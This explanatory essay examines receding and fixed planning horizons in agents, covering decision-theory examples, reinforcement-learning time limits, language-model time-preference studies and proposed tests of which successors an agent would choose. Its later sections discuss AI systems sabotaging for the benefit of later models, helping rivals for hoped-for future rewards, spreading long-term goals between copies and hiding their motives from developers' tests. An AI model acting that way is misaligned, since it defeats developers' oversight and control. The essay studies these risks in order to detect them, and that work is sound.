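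In their example, an investor owns a share priced at 20 and can sell it at any time but can't buy it back. The price changes three times, and each change is equally likely to be either of two amounts:

- In the first period, it rises by 1 or falls by 0.1.
- In the second period, it rises by 0.1 or falls by 10.
- In the third period, it rises by 100 or falls by 0.1.

The investor looks two periods ahead. It is cautious and values an uncertain gain Q at −10 · log E[e^(−Q/10)], where E means the average over all outcomes. At the start, it sees the first two changes and plans to sell after one period, before the likely fall. One period later, it can see the possible rise of 100, so it keeps the share and ends up holding it throughout.

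Cohen and Elliott value both courses of action from the investor's position at the start. Their figures use logarithms to base 10.

| Course of action | Value counting two periods | Value counting all three |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan: sell after one period | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| What happens: hold throughout | −2.49 | 0.47 |

If the investor cares only about its wealth two periods ahead, the change of plan is a disaster, and the example proves that decisions with a moving horizon can be inconsistent. If it cares about its final wealth but can consider only plans that end in a sale within two periods, the same change is an improvement. Cohen and Elliott show that the investor makes the same choices in both cases, so its trades can't tell us which description is correct.

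Offering to force the sale would reveal more. With natural logarithms, the measure is in the same money as the prices. An investor with a limit of care that foresaw its change of mind would pay up to about 6.2 at the start to ensure the share was sold after one period. The forced sale would leave an investor with a limit of sight about 0.66 worse off, but the investor couldn't calculate that figure until it could see the third period.

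Cohen and Elliott call a plan dependable if what the investor eventually does is worth at least as much as the plan, by the investor's original measure of final wealth. They prove that plans made with a moving horizon are dependable as long as the investor can always quit at the horizon. When the horizon moves, the investor can still follow the old plan and quit at the old horizon, and so switches only to a plan that is at least as good by the same measure. Because that measure is time-consistent, the earlier self would also have ranked the new plan at least as high if it could have considered it.

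The condition about quitting fails if an investment ties up money beyond the horizon, and Cohen and Elliott say such decisions require a longer view. It also fails in chess, where a player can't stop the game at the edge of the search and keep the score. Berliner's program has already lost the pawn by the time its search shows that the bishop is still in danger.

### Whether foresight makes the problem disappear

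Cohen and Elliott's investor never tries to predict its own later choices. Their reason for leaving this out is that, to predict what it will do tomorrow, the investor would have to consider everything up to tomorrow's horizon, which is one day beyond today's. It might then as well use that later horizon today. Repeating the argument moves the horizon further away each time, until the problem of a moving horizon "would essentially disappear".

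This is correct for a limit on how far the investor can see, because it already cares about what lies beyond its horizon. Anything it learned while predicting tomorrow's choice would help it choose today. But it usually can't make that prediction. A chess program with time to work out its next search could have used that time to search further now, and reasoning on Monday can't give an agent the information that will arrive on Tuesday.

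The argument doesn't work if the horizon limits what the agent cares about rather than what it can see. A sophisticated receding-horizon agent has to look past its window to predict what its later selves will do, but it gives no weight to the rewards there. In the earlier example with H = 3, the size of the reward at step 4 affects what the agent does at step 1 but adds nothing to its total.

An agent may need to look much further ahead than it cares about. The agent that can take a reward of t/(t + 1) at any step t cares about only two steps, but if the offer lapses after step 1,001, it has to look a thousand steps ahead to predict what its next self will do. Seeing further gives the agent a reason to bind its later selves, but doesn't remove its conflict with them.

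### Better sight or a frozen window

The two agents in the 12-unit example would rank the same successors differently. One cares about three steps at a time, while the other cares about all 12 but plans only three ahead. The table gives each successor's value as the number of units an ideal successor would need to serve the agent's own goal equally well.

| Successor | Value if the agent cares about three steps | Value if it cares about 12 but sees three |
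|---|---|---|
| Frozen window, ending at step 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Exact copy of the present agent | 8 | about 5.7 |
| Planner that sees and cares about all 12 steps | 3 | 12 |

The two kinds of agent rank successors in exactly the opposite order. An agent that doesn't care past its horizon wants a successor that stops at the agent's present cut-off. An agent that can't see past its horizon wants a successor with the same goal and better foresight, and would give up more than half its stock to get one. It would rank a successor with a frozen window last, because that successor would have nothing left after step 3. It could also accept a successor that sees no further than it does but has a good estimate of what any leftover stock will be worth.

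The agents also differ in what they want their later selves to know. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) shows that an agent with time-inconsistent preferences may stop gathering free information because its later selves might use it in ways the agent doesn't want. The agent with H = 3 would gain if its next self never found out about the reward of 3 at step 4. An agent with consistent goals and a limit of sight would want its next self to know as much as possible.

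This distinction matters for safety because a system designed to look only a short way ahead may still have long-term goals. If it does, it has a reason to build a more far-sighted successor, whereas an agent that doesn't care what happens past its horizon would accept some loss to avoid building one.

### A choice that would tell them apart

To test whether an agent doesn't care about rewards past its horizon or just can't see them, an experimenter could tell it about those rewards and see whether its choice changes. Suppose an agent normally plans three steps ahead. At step 1, the experimenter tells it that it can have a reward of 2 at step 3 or 3 at step 4, and makes sure it understands. The agent first says which it would choose if it had to decide immediately. The experimenter then explains that the real choice comes at step 2, and offers a lock that will make the agent take the 2, in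 exchange for 0.1 of the reward at step 1.

| Agent | Choice at step 1 | Buys the lock? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of care, sophisticated | 2 at step 3 | Yes |
| Limit of care, naive | 2 at step 3 | No |
| Limit of sight | 3 at step 4 | No |

The lock alone isn't enough, because a naive agent with a limit of care also refuses it. The first choice isn't enough either, because a fixed-deadline agent with a deadline of 3 would also take the 2. The experimenter can identify that agent only by asking again at step 2.

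An agent might also choose the 2 because it doubts that the later reward will arrive. Gabaix and Laibson suggest checking for this by asking the agent how likely each payment is to arrive. They also propose watching how the agent changes with experience. A patient agent with poor foresight will come to act more patiently and still won't want a lock. A naive agent with inconsistent preferences will learn that it keeps changing its mind, and may start to want one. Their example is a 50-year-old who finally realises that the only way to stop playing computer chess is to delete the app.

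An agent can have both limits, at different distances. If it sees three steps ahead and cares about rewards up to ten steps ahead, telling it about a reward at step 8 will change its choice at step 1, but telling it about one at step 15 will not. An experimenter could find where the agent stops caring by moving the reward further away until telling the agent about it no longer changes its choice.

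## What horizons trained AI systems show

A designer can write a horizon directly into a planning program, but most current AI systems get theirs from training, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The kind of horizon that results depends on details that designers often decide for other reasons, such as whether the system can tell the time.

### A policy without a clock

A fixed-deadline agent acts differently as its deadline approaches. A policy can do this only if its inputs include the time, or something that reveals it. Otherwise the policy can't distinguish the last step from the first and responds to both in the same way.

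Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a two-state game. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and each further step there gives a reward of −1. If an episode lasts ten steps, the best policy is to stay nine times and then jump. A policy with no clock can't tell when it has reached the tenth step. Jumping immediately would earn 1 − 9 = −8, so it does best to stay in A throughout and earn nothing.

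In an endless version of this game, a naive receding-horizon agent with H = 2 would also stay in A forever. Jumping now earns 1 − 1 = 0 within its window and jumping at the next step earns 1, so it keeps putting off the jump. A clock would let the first agent jump at step 10 but wouldn't help the receding-horizon agent, which faces the same comparison at every step.

In another task, a car in a slow queue has to reach an exit before time runs out. Waiting has a 50% chance of moving it forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of causing a crash that ends the episode. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit. With one step left, it should overtake. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if that fails. This plan succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking straight away. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent that could see the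 remaining time learned to adapt in this way. Each agent that could not see it learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous actions for every position.

Lacking a clock doesn't give an agent a receding horizon, however. A learner that can't see the time limit experiences it as a random chance that the episode will end. In a grid task with three steps per episode, each move costs 1 and the larger of two goals pays 50. The learner finds that the episode continues after about two thirds of its moves, so it values a cell that isn't next to a goal at

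−1 + (2/3) × 0.99 × (value of the next cell),

where 0.99 is the ordinary discount factor. The value is 49 next to the larger goal, about 31 two moves away and about 20 three moves away. Apart from the cost of moving, this is exponential discounting by about a third per step, with no cut-off. On a large enough grid, the formula would make the agent set out for a goal seven moves away with three steps to get there. Training with a sharp deadline has produced an agent that has no deadline and, since its discounting is exponential, no motive to bind its later selves.

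This happens with methods that estimate a cell's value from the estimate for the next cell. Methods that use each episode's complete rewards avoid the error, but without a clock they still can't learn to jump at the tenth step.

Agents that can tell how much time remains can learn to exploit a deadline. A simulated hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, gaining some distance and then falling over. Designers who want the robot to keep going can have the learner add its own estimate of what it could have earned after the time limit, instead of counting the future as zero. With this change, a robot trained only on 200-step episodes kept hopping for at least a million steps. The length of the training episodes therefore doesn't determine how far ahead the trained system will pursue its reward.

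Language models can roughly track time by how much text has accumulated, and a prompt can also state a date. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such a date. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum from $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline one to five years away, so only the smaller payment could arrive in time.

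Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, chose the payment that would come too late about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, respected the deadline in 95% to 100% of cases. The smaller Claude models did so by using a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. So the best models can plan for a deadline that someone gives them, but this doesn't show that they have one of their own.

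### What training counts towards an action

Reinforcement learning typically strengthens an action according to its return, the sum of the rewards from that action onwards. If an episode ends at step m and later rewards count in full, the return is exactly the sum that a fixed-deadline agent maximises. Designers often shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, but Redwood Research notes that the agent at each step is then still willing to cede control to the agent at the next.

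MONA trains a model only on each action's immediate reward and the overseer's approval of that action. Suppose the model that writes tests for its own code would earn 5 points of approval for demanding tests and 2 for easy ones, but its code would later score 3 points on the demanding tests and 9 on the easy ones. MONA would favour the demanding tests because they earn more approval, while training on the later score would favour the easy ones.

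This gives the agent a one-step window. Farquhar and colleagues point out that such an agent gains nothing by learning a strategy its overseer can't follow, because the strategy's later success never counts. The agent can still cheat within one step, but they consider this easier to deal with.

A designer who finds MONA too restrictive might count the next few rewards as well. This would create the conflict that both MONA and ordinary training avoid, as the following table shows. The entry for five rewards is inferred from the theory, not from an experiment.

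| Rewards that count towards an action | Horizon this favours | Motive to bind later selves |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward and approval (MONA) | One step | None |
| The next five rewards | Receding, with H = 5 | Yes |
| All rewards until the episode ends | Fixed deadline | None |
| All later rewards, shrinking by a constant factor | No cut-off | None |

Whether the agent in the middle case acted on its motive would depend on how it learned. If it scored actions by the rewards that followed them, its estimates would reflect what its later selves do, like those of a sophisticated planner. If it assumed that each later self would take the best action for the present window, it would be a naive planner.

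Training may not produce the horizon it favours. Redwood Research expects MONA to favour systems that care only about the return on a single action over those that care about the whole episode, but notes that it could instead produce a mix of other drives. Even if a system did learn to seek the return on each action, its horizon would depend on how people used it. For real tasks, an operator might set the approval to zero and reward only the final result. Every action's return would then equal the reward for the whole episode, so the system's horizon would extend to the end of the episode.

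The length of an episode may also be unclear. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which can be smaller than one transcript or span several. A system rewarded for a single small piece of work has little time to gain power, much less than one that treats its whole deployment as an episode.

Selection between training runs can lengthen a horizon further. *Non-myopia stories* imagines AI stamp collectors and an outer loop that, every 50 days, replaces the 50 worst performers with copies of the 50 best. Even if each collector learns from one day at a time, this loop favours those that collect the most over many days. Engineers apply a weaker form of this selection when they compare training set-ups and keep the best. According to the same post, Krueger and colleagues found that an outer loop sometimes makes systems look beyond the current episode, and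 they saw the same effect with one common learning method even without the loop.

### How language models trade money against time

Researchers have also tried to measure horizons by asking language models the kinds of questions that economists ask people. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 immediately and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to sixty months. They fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to each model's choices. The hyperbolic curve closely matched the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The hyperbolic curve tended to fit larger models better, while the exponential curve tended to fit them worse. Neither curve has a cut-off, and the test could not have detected one beyond five years.

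Studies disagree about how steeply models discount. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model discounted more steeply than people, over delays from one month to 50 years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the opposite with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices. They used the formula

x/(1 + kd),

where x is the payment, d is the delay in days, and a larger k means steeper discounting. Their models had a k below 0.005, while the human comparison group had a k of about 0.013. A payment of $100 in 30 days would therefore be worth about $72 immediately to the people, but at least $87 to the models. The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't establish that models have become more patient over time.

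The answers are also unstable. Reasoning step by step before answering made a model with 4 billion parameters more biased towards the present, but made one with 8 billion more patient. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that prompts could shift the choices of two reasoning models towards later payments. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models, including several that reason before answering, did not reliably become more willing to wait when the reward for waiting was larger or the wait was shorter. This makes it hard to infer a discount rate from the answers, let alone a horizon.

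Even a perfect hyperbolic fit would not establish whether a model's preferences are consistent over time. A single round of questions can't distinguish discount weights that depend on how far away a reward is from weights tied to calendar dates, as Halevy's experiment with students showed. A hyperbolic curve can also come from noisy forecasts of the future, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model, or from imitating the people who wrote the training data.

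If the discount weights do move with the present, even a patient model would have a reason to bind itself. A model with k = 0.004 would rather have $110 in 330 days than $100 in 300 days. But on day 300 it would take the $100, because the $110, still 30 days away, would be worth only about $98 to it. Like Miller and Yampolskiy's hyperbolic discounter, this model would want a more patient successor.

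A model's choices in one test may not predict its choices in another, even when the questions are similar. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 showed a stable preference regardless of the order of the options when the prompt mentioned no deadline, but the order largely determined its choice when the prompt included one. The money in these tests is also imaginary, so the answers are weak evidence of what a system would do to get a reward it was trained to pursue.

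Rios-Sialer and colleagues also traced this model's time preference mainly to activity in its middle and upper layers. Adding a pattern of activity there multiplied the model's odds of favouring long-term answers over short-term ones by up to 3.4, but adding more of it made the model's writing worse. An agent with access to its own internals might therefore be able to shift its horizon without retraining. However, this method produces only a general preference for the near or distant future, and freezing a window would require the agent to fix a particular date.

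### Rewards that arrive after the episode

An agent with a window of one step can still care about the distant future if someone might reward that step years later. Mallen's *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026) discusses this worry about AI systems that want a high reward for their current action and do not much mind when it comes.

In May 2026, Redwood Research summarised the argument that whoever ends up in power will probably use at least a little of their resources to reward AI systems that helped, because so little is needed. They could go back to stored records and reward particular actions. They could also run simulations of past systems and reward helpful behaviour there, which gives a system that can't tell whether it is in a simulation a reason to help. Neither method requires contact beforehand, so a system that expected its developers to lose control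 might work for their rivals without ever receiving an offer.

Mallen describes this as plausible but quite uncertain. A good reason to doubt it is that only the fairly immediate consequences of an action affect its reward during training, so many reward-seeking systems may learn not to care about anything that happens years later. This limit is on calendar time, not on the number of steps whose rewards count.

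An agent with a one-step window has no stake in its successor if its reward is final as soon as it acts. If a later payment also counts, it has a stake in any successor that could make the payment or alter the record. A similar problem arose in the design of BoMAI, with rewards stored in a computer's memory. Redwood Research suggests that developers who use one AI system to monitor another could delete the monitor's transcripts, so that nobody can later reward the monitor for what it did. Developers could also train copies of a system in situations that look identical, using reward functions from different people, and deploy only the copy trained on their own reward function.

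Real systems are also likely to have mixed motives. Suppose a system gives 99.9% of its weight to the current episode and 0.1% to some long-term goal. In most choices the long-term goal hardly matters. But if two possible successors would take over only after the episode ends, and choosing either would affect the current episode equally, the long-term goal determines which one the system chooses. Redwood Research makes the related point that a mostly short-sighted system might commit sabotage that benefits it through later models, because it gives little weight to the risk of being caught much later.

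A long-term goal that appears in one running copy of a system may spread to other copies through shared memory files or messages. Redwood Research expects such goals to have an advantage over short-sighted ones, which give a system less reason to preserve or spread them. Testing before deployment could therefore show a short horizon in a system that later acquires a long one.

### Offering an agent a choice of successors

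Redwood Research observed in May 2026 that developers increasingly hand substantial parts of AI development to AI systems. The horizons these systems would choose for their successors are therefore starting to matter in practice. No published experiment seems to have given a running system a choice between successors with stated horizons.

An experimenter could use the stock of 12 units with logarithmic satisfaction. The agent acts at step 1 and can then carry on or hand over to a successor from step 2. The experimenter offers three equally capable successors: one with a deadline at step 3, one with a moving window of three steps, and one that cares equally about every step up to step 12. For each successor, the experimenter records how many units the agent would give up at the start to have it take over.

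The table shows the theory's predictions. A number with a minus sign is how many extra units the agent would need before accepting the successor.

| Present agent | Deadline at step 3 | Moving window of three steps | Cares about all 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receding horizon (H = 3), sophisticated | 4 | 0 | −12.9 |
| Receding horizon (H = 3), naive | 0 | 0 | −25.4 |
| Fixed deadline at step 3 | 0 | −6 | −25.4 |
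| One-step agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cares about 12 steps but sees only three | Refuses at any price | 0 | 5.2 |

Each agent gives a different set of answers. Only the sophisticated receding-horizon agent would give something up to get a successor with a deadline. The one-step agent consumes all 12 units itself, so it has no preference about which successor takes over. The agent in the last row might need help to work out a far-sighted successor's value.

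The experimenter should first try the test on small agents trained with known windows, to check that the payments come out as predicted. With a language model, the stock could be a budget of computing time that the model needs to score well on a long task. The experimenter should describe each successor by what it would do at each step, because words such as "short-term" might influence the choice. The experimenter should also vary the order of the options, which strongly affected Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Carrying out some handovers and only asking about others would show whether the model's stated choices match its real ones.

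A system that wants developers to deploy it may give whatever answers it thinks they want. Redwood Research discusses this problem in "honest tests", where developers truthfully offer an AI system control over its own training inside an isolated environment and watch what it does. If it believes the offer, a system that cares only about reward in the current episode should take the reward even if this reveals its motives, but a system that cares about its influence in deployment would hide them. In the handover test, a system hiding its motives might turn down a far-sighted successor it wanted, and so be mistaken for an agent with a fixed deadline.
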